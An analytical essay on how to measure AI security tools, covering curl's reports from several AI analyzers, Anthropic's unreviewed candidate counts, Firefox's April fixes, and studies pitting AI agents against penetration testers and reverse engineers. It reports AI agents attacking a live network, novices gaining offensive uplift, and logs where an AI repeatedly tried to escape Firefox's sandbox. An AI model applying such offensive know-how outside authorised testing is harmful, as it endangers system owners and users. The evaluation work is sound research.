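Both distortions affect the record of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. It has about 176,000 lines of C code and perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the project continuously runs several static analyzers and OSS-Fuzz and fixes everything they report. So those tools will find almost nothing new in curl, however good they are.

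In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers, working mostly with an AI analyzer called ZeroPath, sent curl more than 200 possible problems, then 47 more, then another 158. Fort sent about 20 that AISLE's system had found. Rogers's first list led to about 50 fixes. The rest were false alarms and minor issues that the maintainers disagreed with or didn't think worth fixing.

Stenberg thinks the AI tools found so much partly because they read code that the older analyzers had never examined. A traditional analyzer needs a working build of the program, and people can build curl in countless combinations for different machines and libraries. With the right build, an older analyzer might have caught one of the reported bugs, a simple memory leak that had been in curl's login code for over a decade. Another bug was in curl's code for telnet, an old protocol for remote logins. The code failed to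 double a byte that telnet treats as the start of a command. Detecting this requires telnet's rules, which aren't built into a general-purpose analyzer, so this bug is better evidence than the leak that AI can do something the older tools can't.

By May 2026, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had prompted 200 to 300 fixes, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Probably a dozen or more of these were for flaws with a CVE, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Then Anthropic's model Mythos got its turn:

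| Date | Tool | Vulnerabilities claimed | Confirmed by curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Mythos | 5 | 1 |
| August 2026 | Mythos, Codex Security | 0 new | 0 |
| Late August 2026 | AISLE | 29 reports | 6 by the next release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

Three of the five claims in May were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The fourth was an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a real but low-severity vulnerability. Mythos also reported about twenty lesser bugs, with few false alarms.

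Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier AI tools and called the hype "primarily marketing". But he also pointed out that the earlier tools led to more fixes because they had "many more and easier bugs to find". This weakens his first point, because if the easy bugs were gone, a short list of findings doesn't show that Mythos was no better than the earlier tools.

But many vulnerabilities remained in curl after the Mythos scan. Soon afterward, Stenberg reported in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. That release, in June, fixed a record 18. AISLE claims six of these in *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl* (2026), which also describes a wave of research that followed Stenberg's post about Mythos. One of the six had been in curl since March 2001, so if AISLE reported it during that wave, Mythos had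 scanned the flawed code and missed it. But comparing one scan with weeks of work by many researchers shows only that Mythos missed real flaws, not that another tool would have done better in a single scan.

### Are AI analyzers better than the older ones?

Stenberg's most favourable judgement is that AI analyzers are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyzer was. The recent counts can't establish this, because they include only flaws that remained after the traditional tools had been used.

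It is better to compare what each type of tool found when it was new. Stenberg writes that the AI tools "dig up more issues than any other tools did before". They also came last, after curl had fixed the easier bugs, which makes their lead more impressive. However, he remembers that fuzzing turned up "a whole slew of problems" in its early years, and he gives no counts for that period. More people may also be searching for bugs now. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024.

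The kinds of flaws found are better evidence than these counts. AI tools can detect that a comment contradicts the code below it, or that curl breaks a rule of a protocol it implements. An analyzer that can't interpret comments or check protocol rules would miss such flaws whether it ran first or second.

### Is a public null result a clean baseline?

On 24 August 2026 Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its system and sent 29 reports. Six became low-severity CVEs in the 2 September release, and AISLE says only one of the 29 was a false alarm. Fort (2026) argues in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the comparison was unusually clean because the baseline was public and predated AISLE's result.

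The date rules out anyone having weakened the baseline after seeing AISLE's result. It also helps that curl's maintainers, not AISLE, decided which reports were real. At least one of the six flaws was probably there for the other tools to find. The advisory for curl's *CVE-2026-80229* (2026) lists a patched release from the old 8.14 branch, which suggests the flaw was in the code well before the summer.

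But a dated baseline can still be unfair. Mythos and Codex Security had searched curl before, and the maintainers had fixed what they found, so their zeros mean that they had nothing more to add. AISLE had also searched curl before, but says it made important improvements to its product in late summer. If those improvements were in place by 24 August, a partly new tool was searching curl for the first time. Stenberg's post doesn't give the number of runs, the prompts or the cost behind the two zeros, and Fort doesn't give AISLE's costs. AISLE also chose to run its tool after seeing the null result, and might not have published if it had found nothing.

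The obvious check is to reverse the order, so that AISLE searches until it finds nothing more and publishes that result before Mythos and Codex Security try. Something loosely similar happened in September, when an Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS Scanner reported a flaw in how curl handles uploads. A malicious server could in theory use it to run code on the user's machine, although Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Stenberg withheld the details in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) to protect existing users, which means the flaw was already in released code and had probably been there during AISLE's August search.

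Fort's article gives the result as six to zero. About two weeks later, Anthropic's scanner had found a flaw more serious than any of the six, which shows how much the score depends on the date and the measure. This isn't a true reversal, because AISLE had not declared its own search finished.

AISLE then did a full audit that produced 18 of the 24 CVEs in curl's October release. The OSS Scanner still found more in November. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed 5 of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one proposed a change that would have created the flaw it reported. The confirmation rate was 11%, compared with 21% for AISLE's 29 reports in August. However, curl had been tightening its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have received a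 CVE under the older standard.

### A second run of the same tool

Language models vary from run to run, so a second run of the same tool can be expected to find things the first run missed. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, measured this for AISLE. They took 95 vulnerabilities AISLE had found in eight projects, including curl, and used a version of each project that still contained them. Ten small or cheap models then searched the relevant files in four runs each. On average, four runs found about 12 to 20 more of the vulnerabilities than one run, depending on the model.

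So in the example with tools A and B, if B finds 10 flaws beyond A's 40, a second run of A might have found just as many new ones. The right control is to give A the same extra budget as B and see what it finds.

Changing tools can still be worthwhile. In HoF-Bench, four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The other three models were weaker individually but partly made up for each other's gaps. When the models were given the study's optional background briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. The benchmark contains only flaws that AISLE found, so it can't show what AISLE's system misses.

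False alarms probably vary between runs too. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) repeated AI reviews of the same JavaScript code five times. The models reported 161 distinct problems not on the reference list, which came from Snyk's own static analyzer, and 80 of these appeared in only one of five identical runs. Of the 158 findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five. Snyk sells the analyzer, and some of the 161 may be false alarms. But if half of a model's extra findings appear only once in five runs, an empty list from a single run is weak evidence that nothing is left.

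### Estimating what both tools missed

The overlap between the flaws two tools find can also help estimate how many flaws neither has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If many animals in the second sample have tags, the population is probably small.

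Tool B found 20 of A's 40 flaws, or half. If B also finds half of all the flaws in the library, its 30 finds imply a total of 60:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of flaws each tool found, and $n_{AB}$ is the number both found. The tools found 50 different flaws between them, so an estimated 10 remain.

This calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not A found it. That is usually wrong, because some flaws are easy for both tools. Suppose the library really has 120 flaws, 24 easy and 96 hard:

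| | Flaws | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Hard | 96 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group separately: 24 × 18 / 18 = 24 easy flaws, and 16 × 12 / 2 = 96 hard ones. But the combined totals are the same as before, so the formula gives 60 when the true number is 120. Most of the overlap consists of easy flaws, so B appears to find half of all flaws when it finds only an eighth of the hard ones. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for flaws of unequal difficulty, but a flaw that no tool can find doesn't affect any of the counts.

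The estimate can also be too high. If a fuzzer finds mostly memory errors and an AI finds mostly missing permission checks, they will share few finds even if few bugs remain.

Counting the overlap is hard too. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing results, partly because the finds aren't independent and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. In the example, a stricter rule that counted 10 matches instead of 20 would double the estimate to 120. The estimate is therefore a rough guide, and it is usually too low when both tools find the same easy flaws.

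### Testing both tools on a frozen version

None of this works on curl's actual record, because the maintainers fix each tool's finds before the next tool runs. That keeps the overlap close to zero, and the formula divides by the overlap. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) credits Geer with a design that avoids this problem, in which one team finds vulnerabilities, nobody fixes them, and a second team searches the same code. It also warns that the estimate may be of little use if developers are changing the code quickly.

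Both tools can search a frozen copy of the code while the maintainers fix the live version, so the test doesn't leave users exposed. Each tool should get the same budget and several runs, and neither should see the other's results. People who don't know which tool produced each report should then judge all the reports by the same standard. The published results should give the number and severity of the flaws that only tool A found, only tool B found, and both found. Readers can then work out what each tool would have added, whether it ran first or second.

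Keeping one tool's findings from another now takes some care. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so an AI agent with internet access could read what another tool had found.

Comparing the tools on a frozen copy of today's curl would still be unfair to fuzzers, because years of fixes have removed the bugs they can find. Using a copy from before curl's fuzzing began would solve that problem, but the AI models' training data probably includes descriptions of its bugs.

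Planting new flaws avoids both problems. The AI Cyber Challenge did this, planting six of its flaws in curl and giving every team the same versions to search. Between them, the AI systems and the fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran missed only 7 of the 63 flaws. Two of those 7 were in curl and required an input that had gone through several steps of encoding or encryption. The AI systems also missed some flaws that the fuzzer could find, often for mundane reasons such as running out of disk space or trying a crashing input only once when the flaw appeared on the second try. But these systems included their own fuzzers, so the result doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of fuzzing. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones.

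The tools could be compared on flaws that occur naturally in new code. curl merges about 11 changes a day, but Stenberg says AI tools already review proposed changes before the project accepts them. The project would therefore have to save each month's changes as developers first submitted them, then run its fuzzers and an AI system separately on that copy. A single month might contain only a few vulnerabilities, so the test would have to run for a long time or include many projects.

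## How are reported successes selected, and how can the failures be counted?

A developer who runs an AI system on many projects and announces only the best finds can make a weak system look strong. Suppose a tool finds a serious flaw in one project out of fifty. After a thousand projects, its developer has twenty successes to report, and readers who see only those can't distinguish the tool from one that nearly always succeeds. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the reported cases are not a fair sample of the cases tried. It can come from the choice of projects, runs, candidates to check, findings to publish and examples to describe.

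Some claims hold even when only successes are reported. For example, one confirmed flaw proves that a system can find such a flaw, however many failures came before it. But we also need to count the failures to know how often the system succeeds, how much a success costs, or whether the system beats another tool.

### Choosing what to search

Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them and partly because their team knew how to exploit them. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), AI developers in general concentrate on these errors because a model can check suspected errors with almost no effort. That paper classed only 17.3% of the CVEs published between January 2024 and September 2026 as types most exposed to discovery by AI. A high success rate on memory errors is therefore weak evidence of how well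 AI finds most other flaws.

An automatic detector also filters which findings people see. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and every one was real. That is a good record for the model and the detector together, but it doesn't show how many suspected bugs the detector rejected. Without such a detector, a person would have had to check those too.

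### One run out of a thousand

In the OpenBSD search that Carlini and colleagues describe, for example, the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but all thousand runs together cost up to $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

The cost per finding depends on which costs and findings are counted. The table below uses the upper limits on cost and assumes 48 findings in total. The third row also assumes that an expert spends two hours checking each finding, at $100 an hour, and confirms half of them.

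| What is counted | Cost | Findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successful run | $50 | 1 | $50 |
| All runs, all findings | $20,000 | 48 | about $420 |
| All runs and checking, confirmed findings | $29,600 | 24 | about $1,230 |
| All runs, only the most serious flaw | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 |

The third row, with real figures for checking, suits a maintainer who wants to fix as many bugs as possible. The last row is better for someone who cares only about flaws as serious as the famous one. The $50 figure shows how little work it took to find that flaw once a copy of the model had started in the right place, but nobody could count on finding it for $50.

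Even $20,000 may be too low an estimate of what it costs to find a flaw this serious. If only half of such thousand-run searches found one, the average cost per find would be $40,000. Besides the OpenBSD success, several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing about $10,000, found several important vulnerabilities. But Carlini and colleagues don't list every project they searched on this scale, so the share of searches that succeed is unknown.

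Their test on about 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points is easier to interpret because they decided beforehand to make one run on each. Mythos Preview therefore caused milder crashes in 8.5% of runs (595) and complete takeovers in about one in 700 (ten).

### The 23,019 candidates

Anthropic's largest published count comes from its own scan of open-source software. The company described the scan in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. It has since kept a public dashboard of the results, which now also covers other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

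| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

It would be easy to read the May column as showing that about 91% of 23,019 candidates, or nearly 21,000, were real. That would follow if the firms had reviewed a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* passes on a warning from the security company Echo that they probably had not, and Anthropic's own figures bear this out. The model had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical severity, which is 27% of the total. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, which would be about 92% of all the reviewed cases. (The match is slightly inexact, because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 itself.)

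Without any assumption about the 21,119 unreviewed candidates, the share of real flaws could lie anywhere between two extremes, one where none of them is real and one where all of them are:

$$\frac{1{,}726}{23{,}019} \approx 7.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}726 + 21{,}119}{23{,}019} \approx 99.2\%$$

Neither extreme is plausible, and the later figures are more consistent with the upper part of the range. Between May and November the firms reviewed about 4,500 more findings and upheld about 96% of them. If they had started with the best candidates and most of the rest were invalid, the rate should have begun to fall. But Anthropic still gives priority to findings rated high or critical, and new searches keep supplying them, so the firms may still be reviewing the best candidates.

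Subtracting the May counts suggests that the firms had reviewed about 150 of the lower-rated candidates and upheld about 140. That is a high rate, but it covers fewer than 1% of almost 17,000 candidates, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the reviewed ones were chosen. Most of the unreviewed high-rated candidates are probably real bugs, but there is little basis for estimating how many of the lower-rated ones are.

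The findings upheld as "real" also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Curl's maintainers confirmed only 11% of the vulnerabilities claimed by Anthropic's scanner but accepted most of the others as ordinary bugs, which helps explain how Anthropic can report a rate of 94%. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, although fixes take time.

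Reviewers confirmed the model's bugs more often than its severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. They projected more than a thousand further critical flaws if that rate held. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of the bugs that the model rated high or critical, but they agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094 of those (69%). Anthropic then used the newer review results to project nearly 3,900 severe flaws among the 6,202 candidates. That projection again assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

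Maintainers were stricter still. Help Net Security looked at 27 findings that had received CVEs. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one was still critical after maintainers and independent scorers assessed them. For Temporal Server, the model described an attacker who could control other users' workflows, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model reading source code can easily miss facts like that. The 27 findings were also a selected group, since all of them had got as far as receiving a CVE.

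### Which findings become public?

Many findings skip a stage in the table, so its rows don't form a single funnel. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports, of which 1,129 (about 70%) went without prior review, at the maintainers' request. Dividing the 97 fixes by the 1,726 upheld findings would therefore mix two groups. The better denominator is the number of reports sent. Maintainers had fixed 6% of the 1,596 reports by May and 12% of 5,087 by November.

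Even the count of reports needs correction over time. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of one another.

Anthropic usually withholds details of a flaw until maintainers have had time to fix it, typically 90 days. This protects users, but the public first sees the flaws that maintainers could fix quickly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company "just says 'trust us'" and found it odd that so few of the flaws had fixes. The slow pace of fixes does not show that the reports are wrong, since Anthropic says some maintainers had asked it to slow down. But Schneier's objection to the missing details is fair, because outsiders could not check the totals.

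Results are selected again when a company chooses examples for an announcement. Anthropic reported in its May update that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, an average of roughly 200 each. It gave a count for one named partner, Cloudflare, which had found 400 such flaws. It also reported that "most" partners had found hundreds, but didn't give results for the others.

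### Firefox's 423 fixes

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox releases in April 2026. In 2025 it had fixed about 20 to 30 a month, and The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* puts the previous record at 76, in March. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total:

| How the bugs came to light | Fixes |
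|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug, while a moderate one requires unusual steps by the victim. Mozilla rated none of the bugs critical, but it makes no technical distinction between high and critical, and reserves the latter rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are using.

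Mozilla usually assigns a "high" rating based on the symptoms of a crash, such as the use of released memory, and doesn't build an exploit to see what an attacker could do. The rating therefore doesn't mean that anyone has a working attack. A single flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox anyway, because the browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer.

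The advisory for Firefox 150 listed only about 40 CVEs because Mozilla had put most of its internal finds into three group entries, which contained 154, 55 and 107 bugs. These add up to 316, more than the 271 attributed to Claude, because they also include bugs from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Only three CVEs credited Claude, and they came from separate reports that Anthropic had sent months earlier. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* instead took the low CVE counts as a sign that many of the 271 were probably less serious.

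Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, write that Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory error it finds internally, and they warn against using CVE counts alone to measure security. The rise in Firefox's CVE count over 2026 therefore comes partly from this change in reporting.

The jump in April is still real. The 180 high-severity bugs alone are more than twice the previous monthly record for bugs of every severity. A generous rating standard can't explain this unless Mozilla loosened it that spring. Fuzzing and other older methods produced only about 37 fixes that month. Mozilla's system also had to build a test case that reproduced each bug, which filtered out most speculative reports. Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports early so that outsiders could inspect them, though it admits its choice of reports was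 "somewhat arbitrary".

Mozilla's April announcement, quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, mentions 22 security bugs found by Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148 and 271 found by Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. That increase reflects a better model, a better scaffold and much more work. The earlier scan covered nearly 6,000 files, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*, but Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, tuned the prompts with its engineers and ran many searches in parallel. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort, much of it to fix the bugs. Opus 4.6 also found many new flaws when it was run in the improved set-up.

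The order of the searches biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since some of the easier bugs had already been found with Opus 4.6 and removed. Running both models in the final scaffold on an old copy of Firefox, with equal budgets, would separate these effects. The April count wasn't final either, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported more in November, found by an OpenAI model. That model searched after months of fixes, so its lower count, 81 against 271, doesn't show that it is weaker.

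### Registering targets and reporting every run

A developer can limit selection by publishing a plan before the search starts. The plan would name the projects and versions, the number of runs, the budget and what counts as a success. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends this practice, called preregistration, for AI research because it lets reviewers separate predictions from explanations that researchers made up after seeing the results. The paper notes that AI research venues don't require it, and that researchers in other fields say it adds stress and makes projects longer.

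Registration can't make the targets representative. A developer can still register projects that suit its tool, or try fifty projects privately and register the ten that went well. Registration also works poorly for open-ended searches, because an early find changes where people look next. Those searches are still worth doing, and their results support claims about a system's abilities, but they don't establish how often it succeeds.

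Reporting every run is the simplest remedy. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that reports need "both numerators and denominators", and asks developers to give the number of runs, the cost of failed ones, the work put into the scaffold, and the time reviewers and maintainers spent. Readers could then calculate the cost per accepted flaw, or the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. Developers can report all of this without revealing how an unfixed flaw works. Simecek and colleagues add that developers should report cumulative results over repeated runs and the number of findings they send to reviewers.

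However, someone has to decide what counts as a run. If a team tries thirty prompts on a project before settling on one, an honest report of the thousand runs that followed still leaves out part of the search. Outsiders usually can't check the log. Even a complete list of runs doesn't show which of the unreviewed findings are real.

### Checking a random sample

Only a review of the unreviewed findings can show that, but the review can cover just a sample of them. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in software for Node.js (a system for running JavaScript outside a browser), provides an example. After automatic checks had sorted the entries, the researchers inspected about a tenth of each group by hand, including entries that the checks had rejected. They drew the entries at random, in proportion to the type of flaw and the period of publication. Of ten entries that one check had rejected,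 nine were invalid. The tenth was valid, which led the researchers to find and fix a mistake in the check.

The same method would have worked on Anthropic's backlog. If reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen candidates and find that a share $\hat{p}$ are real, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If 120 of 200 sampled candidates turned out to be real, the estimate for the unreviewed candidates would be 60%, with a range of about 53% to 67%. That would replace a range of 7.5% to 99.2%, and it would take about a tenth as many reviews as the firms had done by May. Sampling the high-rated and low-rated candidates separately would be better still.

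If experts reviewed a random sample of findings, they would spend time on minor ones while serious ones wait. Anthropic's policy of checking the worst flaws first is right for protecting users, but it makes rate estimates unreliable. Using 200 of the roughly 4,500 reviews since May for a random sample would have been a reasonable compromise. The results would still depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the sample would not include flaws that the AI never flagged.

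### Sealing findings with hashes

When details have to stay secret, a developer can commit to them by publishing a hash, a short string of characters computed from the document that contains them. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash or write a different document that produces the same hash. The developer publishes the document after the fix, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed.

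Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 such hashes in November. Each covers a description of the flaw and the model's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly revise the rating later. Anthropic says that it never removes a hash and that it marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn. This policy matters as much as the hashing, because without it a developer could commit to a hundred findings and reveal only the ten that held up.

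But a hash can't be used to judge quality while the document is secret. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had to leave some of Anthropic's most dramatic claims out of its tests because outsiders could not yet inspect them. The ledger's commitment dates also come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared, so an outsider needs a saved copy of the page to prove when it appeared. The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which leaves out most of the 37,966 candidates.

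Developers could make more use of hashes to register their targets. A developer that doesn't want to announce its targets could publish a hash of the list before the search and the list itself afterwards. This would work only if the developer also had to reveal every list whose hash it had published.

### Publishing searches that found nothing

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the research, warns that systems that improve detection are more likely to be published than systems that don't. Companies have even less reason to advertise a failed search. Maintainers can report some of these failures, as Stenberg did when he posted that two AI tools had found nothing new in curl. A public null result is useful only if it includes the model, scaffold, number of runs and budget.

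Failures can also be informative. Mozilla saw in its logs that the AI had often tried to escape Firefox's sandbox with a technique that had worked for human researchers in earlier years. These attempts all failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the whole technique instead of fixing each bug separately. The list of 271 successes leaves out these attempts. The logs are good evidence that the defence works against the models Mozilla ran, though a stronger model might find a way around it.

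## How should AI be compared with skilled people who have good tools?

A company that decides not to buy an AI security system will usually pay a skilled person who works with fuzzers, scanners and other good tools. Comparing the AI with an old tool that has no skilled user, or with a person who must do by hand what a free program could do in seconds, tends to make the AI's advantage look larger than it would be for a buyer.

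### The four arms of a full comparison

A full comparison has four conditions: the tool alone, a person with the tool, the AI without a person, and a person with both the AI and the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the last three. The AI should have the tool in both of its conditions, because an agent that can run programs would normally use it.

Take the invented image library again, where a fuzzer found 5 flaws, an engineer with tools found 8 and the AI found 12. Suppose the engineer finds 14 when working with the AI. Each pair of arms then answers a different question:

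| Question | Arms compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| What does the engineer add to the fuzzer? | 8 − 5 | 3 |
| What would the project gain by replacing the engineer with the AI? | 12 − 8 | 4 |
| What would the engineer gain from the AI? | 14 − 8 | 6 |
| What does the engineer add once the project has the AI? | 14 − 12 | 2 |

A study that compared only the AI and the fuzzer would report 7 and answer none of these questions. The last difference can also be negative, for example if the engineer dismisses real flaws as false alarms.

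Few studies include every comparison group, although *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes close by comparing novices with AI, novices without it, AI alone, and experts.

### People and agents using the same tool

In security, two linked studies of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) cover most of the arms of this comparison. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 experts and 24 novices two small programs to analyse in IDA Pro, a professional tool that turns machine code into something closer to source code. Each person had help from a language model on one program, chosen at random, but not on the other. With the model, novices earned points for understanding a program at roughly twice the rate, and were no longer distinguishable from the experts in the study. The experts gained little,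 but the models available, such as GPT-4o, are now very old, so an expert might gain much more today.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) then ran nine newer models by themselves on the same two programs, also in IDA Pro. The best three (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K3) averaged 6.6 to 6.8 points out of 7 on one program and 6.0 to 6.2 on the other. The ten best people averaged 6.7 and 5.5. The agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

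The speed advantage is too large to doubt, but the human scores are a rough baseline. Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 people on each program, about half of whom had used a language model on it, so the top ten probably include some who had AI help. The scoring may also favour the agents, because it gives points for mentioning details such as the name of an encryption method, and a model may be more likely than a tired person to write down everything it noticed. Basque and colleagues had added an eighth point for a fully correct solution, partly to credit people who understood a program without naming every part, but the later study's scale stops at seven. Their paper also describes both solutions, so a model trained after its publication in February 2026 could have read them.

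Giving both sides the same tool doesn't necessarily treat them equally. The small open model Gemma 4 31B scored 3.2 on one program when it had to request code from IDA Pro piece by piece, and 6.8 when the researchers put all of IDA Pro's reconstructed code into its prompt. The strongest models showed no clear gain from having all the code in the prompt. A fair trial should let each side use the tool in whatever form suits it.

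### Ten professionals on a live network

Penetration testers try to break into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten testers search a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The testers used standard hacking tools and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

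Several AI agents searched the same network from the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers had built one of them, a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs other models and a final stage checks their reports. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours in each of two set-ups but counted only what it found in the first ten hours.

| | Reports | Valid | False | Total score | Cost per hour |
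|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 0 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 61.2 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 | $18 |

The total score rewards both severe flaws and technically difficult ones. ARTEMIS with several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring, since it also came second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. But it cost about as much per hour as a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but it beat only five of the ten people, and almost half of its reports were false. A summary that combines second place with $18 an hour would be misleading because those results come from different versions.

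Over the ten counted hours, the cost per valid finding was about $66 for the several-model version, $30 for the GPT-5 version and $87 for the average professional. These figures weight all valid findings equally. They also leave out the cost of the people who rejected false reports and the researcher who watched the agents at all times. The professional's figure assumes $60 an hour, based on an average salary, but the study paid each professional a flat $2,000, or $200 an hour for ten hours.

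Each side also missed things that the other found. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. Modern browsers would not load an old server's login page, so the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A professional working with ARTEMIS might therefore have beaten either one alone, but the study did not test this combination.

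Adding a second professional might have helped as much as adding ARTEMIS. The ten people found 49 different flaws between them, most of which were found by only one or two people. Someone who has one tester and money for more help should compare ARTEMIS with a second tester rather than with no extra help.

The conditions also differed from those of a normal engagement, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. The university scanned its systems every month and fixed what the scanner found, so many of the easiest flaws had probably been removed already. The test had ten people and one run of each ARTEMIS set-up, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do much better.

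### Less skilled attackers

A larger trial did include people working with AI, but it focused on attackers without expert skills. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

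The AI made no statistically clear difference to how many people completed a whole attack. On the easiest of the three attacks, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without the AI. Refusals reduced the AI's value, since half the people with access to it had at least one request refused.

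These results were soon outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking. People in the earlier trial had used AI as a chatbot for up to eight hours.

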